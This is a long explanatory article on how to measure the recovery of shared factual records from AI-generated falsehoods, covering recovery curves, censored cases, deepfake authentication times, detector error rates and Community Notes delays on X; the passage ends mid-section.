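# Measuring how quickly a shared factual record recovers from AI-generated falsehoods

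## What it means for a factual record to be contaminated and to recover

A shared factual record is the set of sources that people with different views rely on as a common account of what happened. It includes encyclopedias, newspaper archives, court files, scientific journals and the answers that AI chatbots give to factual questions. The record is contaminated when a false claim or a fabricated item, such as an invented quotation or a faked photograph, enters it. It recovers as the measured level of error falls back towards its level before the contamination.

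Errors entered shared factual records long before computers, and people corrected many of them late or never. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, has made fabrication so easy that researchers now study the speed of repair as a question in its own right. They have no agreed measure of it. Psychologists test what people still believe after a correction, and Wikipedia researchers time edits, but some of the broader measures exist only as proposals.

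Documents, the answers of AI systems and people's beliefs can recover from a falsehood at very different speeds. In March 2009 Shane Fitzgerald, a student at University College Dublin, put an invented quotation into the Wikipedia article on the composer Maurice Jarre, who had just died. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009), Wikipedia's volunteer editors deleted it twice on 30 March, once after six minutes, and a third insertion lasted about 25 hours. By then obituary writers in several countries had copied the quotation, and their newspapers treated it as genuine for weeks, until Fitzgerald wrote to tell them it was invented. The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries* reported that it remained on dozens of blogs, websites and newspapers after Wikipedia and the Guardian had corrected it. Nobody surveyed the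 readers, so it is unknown how many believed the quotation or for how long. A chatbot that drew on those leftover pages today could still repeat it.

### From first appearance to last copy

A false claim that runs its full course passes through seven stages, and most of them have a measure of their own.

| Stage | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The claim or item becomes public | Starts the clock for both waiting times below |
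| First challenge | Someone doubts it in public | None of its own; a date on the way to a verdict |
| Verdict | A well-supported public finding that the item is genuine or fabricated | Time to authentication |
| Visible correction | A correction appears where people meet the claim | Time to visible correction |
| Exposure to the correction | People who saw the claim see the correction | Correction reach, as a share of those exposed to the claim |
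| Belief change | Some of those people stop believing the claim | Residual belief (what remains above the baseline), and how long the change lasts |
| Removal from later documents | New texts and AI answers stop repeating the claim | Persistence |

A falsehood can be removed from the record before anyone publicly establishes that it is false. Wikipedia's editors deleted the Jarre quotation because it had no source, weeks before anyone established in public that Fitzgerald had made it up. The deletion did not alert reporters who had already copied the quotation. The recovery can be timed as 25 hours if it ends at the deletion, or as weeks if it ends when the fabrication was publicly established.

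Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposes a measure called correction latency, which combines the time a community takes to converge on whether an item is authentic with the reach of the rebuttal. The idea is sensible, but combined measures need care because the score could improve when verdicts come faster, even if fewer people see them. Ferrara suggests the measure for future research and reports no values.

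### The recovery curve

Engineers who study blackouts and other breakdowns plot a system's performance against time and call the result a resilience curve. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the practice to Bruneau and colleagues, who in 2003 measured the loss as the area of the triangle formed by the dip in performance. For a factual record, the curve is inverted because error rises and then falls.

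Let E(t) be the level of error at time t. It can be the share of people who believe a false claim, or the share of documents or AI answers that repeat it. Let B be the baseline, the level that would have existed without the claim, and P the peak. Then:

- Excess error at time t = E(t) − B
- Remaining share of the excess, R(t) = (E(t) − B) / (P − B)
- Half-recovery time = the time from the peak until R(t) first falls to 1/2
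- Accumulated error, A = ∫ (E(t) − B) dt, the area between the curve and the baseline

Suppose 5% of a population would believe an invented claim through guesswork or confusion even if it never circulated. When the claim spreads, belief jumps to 25%, then falls to 15% after a week and 9% after 30 days. The excess is 20 percentage points at the peak and 10 points after a week, so the half-recovery time is seven days. After 30 days the excess is 4 points, and R is 4/20, or one fifth. Linear interpolation between the three measurements gives an accumulated error of 105 point-days for the first week and 161 for the remaining 23 days, a total of 266. In a population of one million, that is 2.66 million person-days of extra false belief.

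The half-recovery time is a poor predictor of later recovery. If the excess had kept halving every seven days, belief would have fallen to about 6% after a month, not 9%. Fast recovery also doesn't mean little harm. Suppose a second invented claim raises belief from 5% to 10% and holds it there for the whole month. Belief never recovers in that time, yet the claim accumulates only 150 point-days of excess belief.

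Todman, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance*, faced the same problem in soil science. They separated the degree of return, the time taken to settle, the rate of return and the area under the curve, and showed that these measures can rank the same two responses differently. They advised against adding the four into one score, because they overlap and the sum would count some aspects twice. They also recommended at least twelve measurements over the period of the expected response, while the invented example has three.

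Ratios can also mislead, because a longer time window can raise the score for the same episode. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) includes among its engineering metrics the area under the actual performance curve divided by the area under the curve without a disruption. If "performance" means the share of people who do not hold the false belief, the invented claim scores 0.91 over its month. Over a year, with belief back at baseline from day 30, the same episode scores 0.99, so any such score needs to be reported with its time window.

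Most of the work in measuring recovery is choosing the baseline. In *Causal resilience curves*, Zhang, Hörcher and colleagues (2023) studied disruptions on the Hong Kong metro and objected to the usual comparison with a "normal" day. Breakdowns cluster in rush hours and bad weather, which slow passengers anyway, so the comparison mixes those effects with the effect of the breakdown. They instead used a weighted average of undisrupted days chosen to resemble the disrupted one. False claims cluster too. Faked war footage appears during wars, when people are already confused about events, so a baseline taken from a quiet month would overstate how much confusion the footage caused.

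### Claims that nobody has corrected yet

Each curve describes only one claim, so researchers have to follow many claims to find out how quickly a record recovers in general. Some of those claims will still be uncorrected when the study ends. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that researchers know only the minimum time to correction.

Leaving out uncorrected claims makes recovery look faster than it is. Suppose a researcher follows eleven false claims for 100 days. Editors correct seven of them, on days 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 60 and 90, and leave four untouched. The median over the seven corrected claims is 10 days. The median over all eleven is 60 days, because more than half of the claims had been corrected only after the sixth correction, on day 60.

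The standard way to handle censored claims is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. On each date when claims are corrected, it multiplies the estimated share still uncorrected by (1 − d/n), where d is the number corrected on that date and n is the number that were uncorrected and under observation just before. A censored claim counts in n until observation of it ends. The method assumes that censored claims were as likely to be corrected later as those that stayed under observation.

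The measured recovery time depends on whether uncorrected cases are included and on when timing starts and stops. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed 762 citations of retracted scientific papers. Editors had corrected 484 by October 2024, and 278, more than a third, were still uncorrected. The median time to correction was 1,344 days when the uncorrected citations were included as censored cases. Timing began once a paper was both retracted and cited, and ended when editors removed the citation or added a warning to the article's text. A notice in the reference list did not count as a correction.

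Comparisons over time are especially prone to this error. Any claim from last month that has already been corrected was corrected within a month, so a chart of median correction times that includes only corrected claims will tend to show recovery speeding up even if nothing has changed. No estimator can account for claims that nobody has noticed, because they never enter the sample. Fitzgerald told the Irish Times that he doubted anyone would have found the Jarre hoax without his confession.

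*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a formal treatment of networks of software agents, sets the recovery time to infinity if the agents never regain accurate knowledge. It also defines a separate durability time, which runs from when the agents regain accurate knowledge until they lose it again. Both conventions also work well for public records, where a deleted claim can come back.

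### Recovery, resistance and trust

Resistance is the ability to keep a false claim out, or to keep its effect small. *Integrating Ecological and Engineering Concepts of Resilience in Microbial Communities* distinguishes resistance from the ability to regain function after a disturbance, and notes that a system can be high in one and low in the other. If a hoax raises public belief in a false claim from 5% to 7% and belief stays there permanently, the public is resistant but does not recover.

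Writers on misinformation often use "resilience" for both resistance and recovery. In *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility*, Jalli (2025) borrows the term and the idea of stress tests from the governance of financial and climate risk. Jalli defines resilience as the capacity of information systems to withstand shocks without critical failures, which is closer to resistance than to recovery.

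Epistemic security is a broader concept. The Alan Turing Institute's 2020 report *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies* calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, a report by the British think tank Demos with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), describes it as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". For that project, 30 experts mapped four imagined crises, including a bank run fed by deepfakes. Speed matters here mainly because official accounts can come too late. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), Seger gives the example of the 2024 riots after an attack in Southport, England, where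 invented stories about the attacker filled the gap left by delayed official reporting. These definitions explain what is at stake, but they do not provide a quantity to plot.

Ferrara describes two ways a society can fail once fabrication is easy: credulity, where people believe convincing fakes, and cynicism, where they believe nothing, including true evidence. A cynical public would score very well on a recovery curve, because belief in any false claim would fall quickly to the baseline. This is another reason to separate trust from recovery. Researchers can detect cynicism by also measuring belief in comparable true claims and counting disbelief in them as error.

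### Hard cases for the definition

Some claims remain in dispute. While the evidence is open, researchers cannot score belief in such a claim as error or draw a recovery curve for it, and the claim is a censored case for time to authentication. Agreement cannot replace a verdict, because a community can converge on the wrong answer. This is a weakness in any measure built on consensus, including Ferrara's. Researchers can still score whether the record accurately describes the state of the evidence. An article that presents an open question as settled is in error, whatever the answer turns out to be.

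Corrections can be wrong. Suppose a fact-checker labels a genuine video as AI-made, and belief that it is genuine drops from 60% to 20%. The error, failure to accept a true item, has doubled from 40% to 80%, but a graph that treats the video as fake would show a quick recovery. The false correction is a new contamination, so researchers have to time recovery from it separately. They also have to redraw the earlier curve when a better-supported verdict replaces the old one.

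A record that was inaccurate before it was contaminated can return to its earlier state and still be wrong. Todman and colleagues give the example of a heavily polluted soil that returns to its lifeless state after every disturbance. The soil is highly resilient in one sense, but this doesn't help anyone trying to clean it, so they refer to a degree of "return" rather than recovery. Similarly, suppose an encyclopedia gives an outdated death toll of 40 when the true figure is 55, a fabricated 400 replaces it, and an editor restores the 40. The excess error is gone, but the article is still wrong. A careful study would therefore report the absolute error alongside the excess error.

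Retracted papers combine several of these problems. Shi and colleagues collected 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers, and just over half were added before the retraction, when editors had no notice of a problem. If a paper's data were fraudulent, the article citing it was misleading from the day the citation was added. Measuring recovery time from the retraction is fair to the editors, though starting from the citation more closely reflects what readers experienced.

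### What generative AI changes

These stages predate AI, but AI has changed the economics. Work that once took a video editor or a voice actor now takes a prompt, as Ferrara points out, and one person can produce thousands of variants of a message and keep whichever catches on. Corrections usually address a particular item or wording, so each variant may need its own. If different groups receive different versions, there may be no common claim to rebut. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, adds that detection and response remain slow and costly compared with production. Ferrara expects correction latency to increase as a result, which is plausible but not yet supported by a measured trend.

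AI systems can also train on text that other systems generated. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models this loop mathematically, with each new system training partly on earlier data and partly on social content that may already contain errors. In the model, improvement slows as a system gets better, while deterioration accelerates once errors enter the loop. This would mean that a claim that had nearly disappeared could rise again on the recovery curve when a new system learned it from old copies.

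Realistic falsehoods are harder to identify. Wikipedia's editors rejected the Jarre quotation because it had no source. A synthetic recording has a familiar voice and face, and software that detects such fakes is still imperfect, especially, Ferrara notes, after compression or re-encoding. Institutions making serious decisions therefore need a documented history of the file, starting with the device that captured it, but much of what circulates online has no such history.

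## Time to authentication: how long until an item is shown to be real or fake

Time to authentication is the time between an item's first public appearance and a well-supported public verdict that it is genuine or fabricated. The item may be a video, photograph, recording or document. Both the start and end dates are hard to determine, and the result for a single item can change by weeks depending on which events a researcher picks.

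### Where timing starts and stops

Researchers may not know when an item first appeared, so they usually start from the earliest copy they can find. After floods hit Nepal and Tibet on 26 August 2026, an X user posted a video of water destroying a village street. The American fact-checking site Lead Stories judged it AI-generated. Its *Fact Check* (2026) dates the post 26 August, while the embedded copy shows 27 August. X's post numbers encode the posting time, which for this post was 02:08 UTC on 27 August. Both dates are right, because it was still the evening of the 26th in the United States. Lead Stories archived the post just under 18 hours later and dated its verdict 27 August. Authentication therefore took between about 18 and 29 hours, or longer if someone had posted the video elsewhere first.

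The interval could end at the first public doubt, the first expert verdict, the first published fact-check or an official confirmation. On 15 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Iranian state media circulated a clip that appeared to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that some viewers quickly questioned the clip, so an interval ending at the first doubt would be short. Experts then disagreed. Members of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network run by the human rights group WITNESS that analyses suspected fakes for journalists and fact-checkers, found evidence of generative AI. BBC Verify and the forensics professor Hany Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. The case was still open when the article was published on 28 July, so it is censored, with a waiting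 time of at least 43 days.

The first doubt is a poor endpoint for measuring time to authentication, because people doubt real footage too. Using the first expert verdict favors the fastest expert, even if that expert is wrong. A published fact-check at least has a date and gives evidence that others can check. Officials sometimes have direct knowledge that analysts lack, but they can also be parties to the dispute. Israel's foreign minister, for example, posted a video of a strike on Tehran's Evin prison that was probably fake.

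An official statement can also settle what happened without settling whether the file is genuine. On the morning of 22 May 2023, several Twitter accounts, some with paid verification badges, shared a fake photograph of smoke rising beside the Pentagon. The local fire department announced that same morning that there had been no explosion, and nobody had to analyse the picture first. The S&P 500 share index had briefly dipped by about 0.3%, and the denial was little help to anyone who had already sold. In the Borhan Street case, the strike and the deaths were real, and only the clip was in doubt. A study needs to state whether it is timing the verdict on the event or the verdict on the file.

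### Ways of reaching a verdict

The quickest checks take seconds and rely on a record attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for these records, called Content Credentials. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) describes how they work. A camera or editing program records information about the file, such as which device captured it and how it was edited, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. The signed record also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Checking software recomputes the hash, and if anyone has altered the file since it was signed, the two codes will not match.

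An article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI harms, lists Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the standard's backers, but participation is voluntary. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, March 2026) still described adoption as limited. Screenshots and re-recordings lose the record, and a valid signature confirms only the file's history. The Borhan Street clip was a recording of a monitor playing CCTV footage, so a signature from the phone that filmed the monitor would have authenticated the recording but not the CCTV footage. Fuller records would speed up authentication, but Alimardani and Gregory want them to exclude the creator's identity, because governments could use them to trace dissidents.

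Watermarks, by contrast, mark what is synthetic. Google's generators embed an invisible pattern called SynthID in their output, and anyone can test an image for it by uploading the file to Google's Gemini app. The test takes seconds, and a positive result is strong evidence that the image is synthetic. Some fakes even keep their visible marks. Alimardani and Gregory found AI videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv that still carried the label of Google's Veo video generator.

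A missing watermark does not prove that an image is real, because the image may come from a generator that adds no mark or one whose mark the checking tool cannot read. Suppose half of the suspicious images in a newsroom's queue are AI-made, and 30% of those carry a readable mark. Out of 200 images, 100 are real and 70 are AI-made without a readable mark. An image with no readable mark therefore has a 41% chance (70 out of 170) of being AI-made, down from 50% before the test. Likewise, missing credentials do not prove that an image is fake, since most genuine photographs have none.

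When there is no record to read, people turn to forensic classifiers, which are sold as AI detectors. These programs look for statistical traces of generation or editing. They also return a result in seconds, but their accuracy drops on material unlike their training data. Erokhin and Komendantova compare detectors of faked faces by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Xception, a widely used baseline from 2019, averaged 0.945 on data like its training set and 0.772 on other data. Face X-ray, from 2020, fell from 0.939 to 0.699.

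Small changes to a file can change a detector's result. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes a tool that stopped recognising a famous deepfake of Barack Obama after someone lowered the resolution and trimmed the end. Many detectors also look mainly for faces, so they are poorly suited to footage of explosions and floods. Tech Policy Press' *AI Detection Was Built for Faces* points out that fakes of climate disasters often spread during emergencies, when people have only minutes to check them. Lead Stories ran the Nepal video through a detector, which gave a 97.2% likelihood of AI generation, but the visible errors were more persuasive evidence. The motorcycles were oversized, and a building and a tree appeared from nowhere as the camera moved.

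Detectors also mislabel real pictures as AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading tools for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Overall, the tools called authentic images AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time. At the overall rate, a detector checking a feed of 900 real images and 100 fakes would wrongly flag about 120 real ones, more than the number of fakes.

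WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, launched in March 2023, handles real disputes and has access to some of the most advanced detectors. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that these detectors failed to give reliable results in 36% of cases. Nearly two thirds of the cases were audio recordings, where background noise and cross-talk hide the traces of manipulation. Journalists and fact-checkers send the Force material they could not settle themselves, so 36% probably overstates the failure rate on everyday fakes.

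In a third of the cases the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or the accounts that had shared the item. Much of this is ordinary investigative work, such as geolocation, which matches buildings, signs and terrain in a picture to maps and satellite images. A search for earlier copies may turn up the material a fake was made from. The Evin prison video, for example, contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that one team generated its own AI version of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure's voice and compared it with a recording said to be of him.

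Human checking can be fast when a fake is carelessly made. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* reports that on 9 April 2026 a BBC Verify journalist took only hours to identify a supposed photograph of the aftermath of Iran's January crackdown as AI-generated. The shop signs were nonsense and the bodies had anatomical errors. Harder cases can take weeks or never be resolved. Checkers need other footage, people at the scene and someone who knows the language, and a war can cut off access to all three. During the internet shutdown Iran imposed in February 2026, connectivity fell to 1% of its normal level.

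### How long verdicts take

The most detailed timings predate generative AI and concern rumours, most of which had no file to examine. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) covers 330 Twitter conversations about nine news stories, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. Journalists on the team marked the tweet that settled each rumour. The median time to resolution was about 2 hours for true rumours and more than 14 for false ones. A likely reason is that one statement from the police or an airline can confirm a true rumour, while a false one may stay unresolved until someone with direct knowledge denies it. When Vladimir Putin disappeared from public view for ten days in March 2015, rumours of illness and death lasted until he reappeared.

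Those medians leave out most of the 330 conversations, because the journalists found a settling tweet for only 129. They classed 159 rumours as true, 68 as false and 103 as unverified. A median that included all 330 might lie beyond the end of the observation period. Counting users' opinions would not have settled the rest, because Zubiaga and colleagues found that users tended to support every unverified rumour, true or false. The conversations are also not independent cases, since they cover only 140 separate stories.

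Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, measured how long Reddit threads took to receive a first comment asking for or offering evidence, a much earlier event than a verdict. They collected 865 threads from January and early February 2026 about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Their software identified the comments by web links and by words such as "source" and "proof". On r/moltbook, a forum given to speculation and personal experience, the median wait was 4.2 hours in the highest-scoring quarter of threads and about 20 minutes in the rest. On r/openclaw, a more technical forum, the median was 0.00 hours in both groups, or within 18 seconds of the post, which looks more like an automatic reply containing a link than a reader checking a claim.

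These medians cover only threads that received such a comment; 357 of 448 threads on r/moltbook and 248 of 417 on r/openclaw never did. Shi and DiFranzo included those threads in a separate analysis, censored at the end of the data. But that analysis assumes someone might still ask for a source in a thread that everyone has abandoned.

The paper's conclusion that verification comes later in more popular threads may have a simpler explanation. A thread that stays active for days can receive its first request for evidence much later than one that dies within an hour, so popular threads would show longer waits even if their readers were no less sceptical. On r/moltbook, 33% of popular threads had a request for evidence or an offer of it, compared with 16% of the others, which contradicts the abstract's suggestion that popular threads more often lack verification. A thread on r/openclaw also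 needed a score of only 3 to count as popular.

For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a median reporting delay of one day after 2021, in a set of 296 incidents from 2017 to September 2025. The Nepal video fits that figure well. But a report does not always establish whether an item is real or fake, and the database includes only fakes that somebody noticed. Authentication can take much longer when experts disagree, as they did over the Borhan Street clip, and a median of one day is compatible with a long tail of such cases.

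### Genuine items that people call fake

The measure covers both confirming real items and exposing fakes, and for suspected AI media, confirming real items may take longer. A single impossible shadow can expose a fake, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that a recording is real. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak (2025) say that proving a lack of manipulation is inherently harder than finding manipulation. Zubiaga and colleagues found the opposite order for rumours, with true ones resolved faster than false ones, but nobody has yet timed enough disputed recordings to be sure that the order is reversed for them.

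During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a video showed the vice-presidential candidate Matthew Opoku Prempeh promising to return seized excavators to small-scale miners, a sensitive subject in a country fighting illegal mining. His campaign team said the video was doctored. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) describe how that claim was checked. Journalists compared versions of the video filmed from different angles. The broadcaster GHOne asked two sign-language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, and got two different answers. Finally, four expert teams from WITNESS's network examined the footage and found no evidence of AI manipulation. Politicians' attempts to discredit authentic material in this way made up a third of the cases that reached the network in 2024.

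The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such denials the liar's dividend. As fabrication gets easier, it becomes more plausible to dismiss real evidence as fabricated. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for this benefit in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. Falsely calling the scandal misinformation raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when the report was text, but was largely ineffective when it was video. The video result needs retesting because the experiments predate Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, and Wojciak and anlen report that public doubt about authentic footage rose sharply after such models became available.

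People who deny that a photograph is real can now support the claim with fake forensic evidence. On 1 March 2026 the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. An X user then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures and answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT as evidence that the pictures were AI-generated. Experts who examined the heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani said they did not resemble real forensic output, and one thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. Kouchari published the unedited photographs on 2 March. Authentication took one day if the photographer's originals are enough, but could have taken as long as 16 days if it requires an independent assessment, since anlen and Alimardani published their article on 17 March.

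The evidence existed from the start because a second agency photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. But many people already distrusted Kouchari's employer, an outlet affiliated with the Iranian state, and Kouchari wrote that even the raw files would not persuade them. Time to authentication therefore depends partly on whose verdict counts. A researcher has to decide this in advance, or the same photographs will count as authenticated in one community and permanently disputed in another.

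Genuine pictures can also outnumber fakes in a crisis. *The First AI War*, published by the European Digital Media Observatory, describes what the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh found on 13 June 2025. They expected old images passed off as new, but found authentic photographs labelled as fake, including one of a body in rubble that some users wrongly said was from Syria. A study that measured only how quickly fakes were exposed would have missed most of that day's errors.

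### Reporting real and fake items separately

A single average hides which half is slow. If checkers expose fakes in a day and take a month to clear real videos, a sample consisting mostly of fakes will look healthy while anyone wanting to deny real evidence has weeks in which to do it. Separate figures run into a difficulty, though, because an unresolved item has no label and belongs to neither group. One solution is to follow all disputed items together and report three shares at each time t after first appearance:

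- G(t) = the share with a verdict of genuine
- F(t) = the share with a verdict of fabricated
- U(t) = the share with no verdict, so that G(t) + F(t) + U(t) = 1

Of the conversations Zubiaga and colleagues studied, 48% ended as true, 21% as false and 31% as unverified. When observation ends at different times for different items, statisticians estimate these shares with the Aalen–Johansen method, which extends Kaplan–Meier to events with more than one possible outcome. Using Kaplan–Meier for the fakes alone, with items judged genuine treated as censored, would overstate the share of items exposed as fake, because a video already shown to be real would count as one that could still turn out to be fake.

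Reports of speed must also include the rate of wrong verdicts, again separately for real and fake items. Suppose two fact-checking desks each examine 100 genuine images. The first publishes every verdict after one hour and wrongly calls 13 images fake, close to the average error rate in NewsGuard's audit. The second takes 24 hours and makes one mistake. At either desk, a wrong verdict stands until ten days after the image appeared.

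| | Fast desk | Slow desk |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first verdict | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Genuine images first called fake | 13 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Total time without a correct verdict | 3,207 image-hours | 2,616 image-hours |

The fast desk has a much shorter median time, but its images spend more time in total without a correct verdict. Its 13 mistakes account for 3,120 of the 3,207 hours. These mistakes may do further damage if they lead platforms to put warning labels on real pictures. Measuring only the time to the first verdict would leave all of this out, so studies should also record when a verdict was overturned and count the item as unresolved or wrongly resolved until then.

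## Time to visible correction: how long until readers can see that a claim is false

Time to visible correction is how long it takes for a correction to appear where people see the claim. It can be much longer than time to authentication, because fact-checkers often publish a verdict in one place while the claim circulates in another. Lead Stories judged the Nepal flood video AI-generated within about a day, but published its verdict on its own website. People who saw the video on X would learn of the verdict only if someone attached it to the post or they went looking for it, and many never look. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 finding that more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking site.

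The delay is easiest to study on X, where users write corrections called Community Notes that appear beneath misleading posts. X publishes the notes, their ratings and when their status changes. Meta and TikTok have copied the system without the same openness, according to Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes*, so most of the evidence on delays comes from X.

### How a note reaches readers

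X began testing the system in January 2021 and extended it worldwide in December 2022. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, describe how it works:

1. A contributor proposes a note explaining why a post is misleading, usually with a link to a source. Contributors need a six-month-old account and a verified phone number, and they earn the right to write notes by first rating other people's.
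2. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. During this time it has the status "needs more ratings", and the public cannot see it.
3. An algorithm checks whether contributors with differing views agree that the note is helpful.
4. If they do, X displays the note beneath the post.

The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints only from how they have rated other notes. A note needs at least five ratings before the system considers it, and X locks the note's status after two weeks (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). Roughly, the algorithm estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who share its slant, and scores the note only on the rest. X displays notes that score about 0.40 or more. A few dozen helpful ratings from both political camps could therefore be enough to get a note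 displayed, even though hundreds from one camp may not be.

This rule protects readers from one-sided corrections, but it also holds back accurate ones. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes in an analysis of the 2024 US elections. They considered 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two had appeared. Proposing more notes doesn't always help. The post of Donald Trump's August 2023 mugshot attracted 90 proposed notes, the most in Mohammadi and colleagues' data, but none was displayed.

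### How long notes take

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, timed 30,791 English-language notes on health posts, collected up to August 2025. The median time was 10.4 hours from a post to its first note, and 7.2 hours from the note to a verdict of helpful or not helpful. A tenth of the waits for a verdict lasted more than 76 hours. However, 87.9% of the notes never received a verdict and stayed at "needs more ratings".

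Wu and colleagues add the two medians to get 17.6 hours, but this is only a rough guide because the medians of separate stages do not generally add up to the median total time. Contributors also rejected 742 of the 3,713 notes that received a verdict, so those verdicts did not produce a correction the public could see.

*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter delays for 48,295 health notes collected up to October 2025. The median wait for a first note was 6.1 to 7.1 hours, depending on whether the post had images or video, and the verdict took another 6.4 to 7.3 hours. The shorter delays may not reflect progress, since the two collections end only ten weeks apart. Fu and colleagues also timed only the 13% of notes that received a verdict, whereas Wu and colleagues appear to have timed first notes more broadly. Notes with a verdict probably came sooner than the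 rest, since Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that late notes are less likely to be rated helpful. The share of notes without a verdict was almost the same, at 86.9%.

Across posts on all subjects, the median delay from post to displayed note has stayed between 14 and 18 hours. The earliest figure comes from *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024).

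| Study | Period covered | Median delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | 14.3 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022 to June 2024 | 18.1 hours | 62.9 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | March 2024 to March 2025 | 15.6 hours | – |

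Means can be several times higher than medians because some notes arrive very late. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas put the mean even higher, at 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022 (Fortune, 2025). The two-week lock, which X introduced in January 2023, may partly explain the fall. A note that might once have appeared after three months now never appears, which lowers the mean without showing any reader a correction sooner.

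Delays can be much longer in a crisis. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in autumn 2024. Together the posts had more than 111 million views. Only five of them (10%) displayed a note, after a typical delay of 46 hours (called an average in the study's summary and a median in its text). A delay based on five posts is a weak estimate, and the 45 posts without a note are the more important result. In a similar sample about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, just over 20% of the posts received a note.

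Displayed notes can also disappear. An influencer who had called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured" weather event asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down the note on that post. Ratings of "unhelpful" surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. A study that measures only how long a note takes to first appear would still count the post as corrected.

### Replies that arrive before the note

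People often object to a false post long before a Community Note appears. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, analysed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts. They used a language model to find fact-checking comments, which they define as replies that challenge the post and give specific reasoning or evidence. The median time to the first such comment was six minutes. The median time until someone wrote a note was 9.7 hours, and readers could not yet see the note then.

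The six-minute figure is probably too short, because the first comment the model flags as a fact-check sets the recorded time, and some flags are wrong. The model agreed with human annotators on about 91% of a 100-comment test set, and its reported scores imply that it wrongly flags about 7% of ordinary comments. If the errors are independent, the model has about a three-in-four chance of flagging at least one of the first 20 replies to a post when none of them contains a fact-check. Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter check on 1,734 comments that linked to fact-checking sites, and about half of these came before the first note.

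A comment should count as a visible correction only if people who see the claim also see the comment. A note appears directly beneath the post, while a reply is visible mainly to people who open the thread. The posts in this sample averaged about 1,200 replies each, and only 15% of the replies were fact-checking comments. The model also classified replies by whether they were meant to correct the post, not by whether they were accurate, so the first fact-checking comment could itself be wrong.

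The first comment is therefore better treated as the first challenge, and the display of a note as the visible correction. The 9.7 hours until a note is written is not the time to either event. A reply could count as a visible correction if the platform pinned it beneath the post for everyone to see.

### Comparing the delay with the post's audience

A correction delay that is harmless for a claim people read over months can be far too long for one that spreads in an afternoon. Let F(t) be the share of a post's eventual audience that has seen it t hours after publication. If a correction note appears after d hours, F(d) is the share that saw the post without the note.

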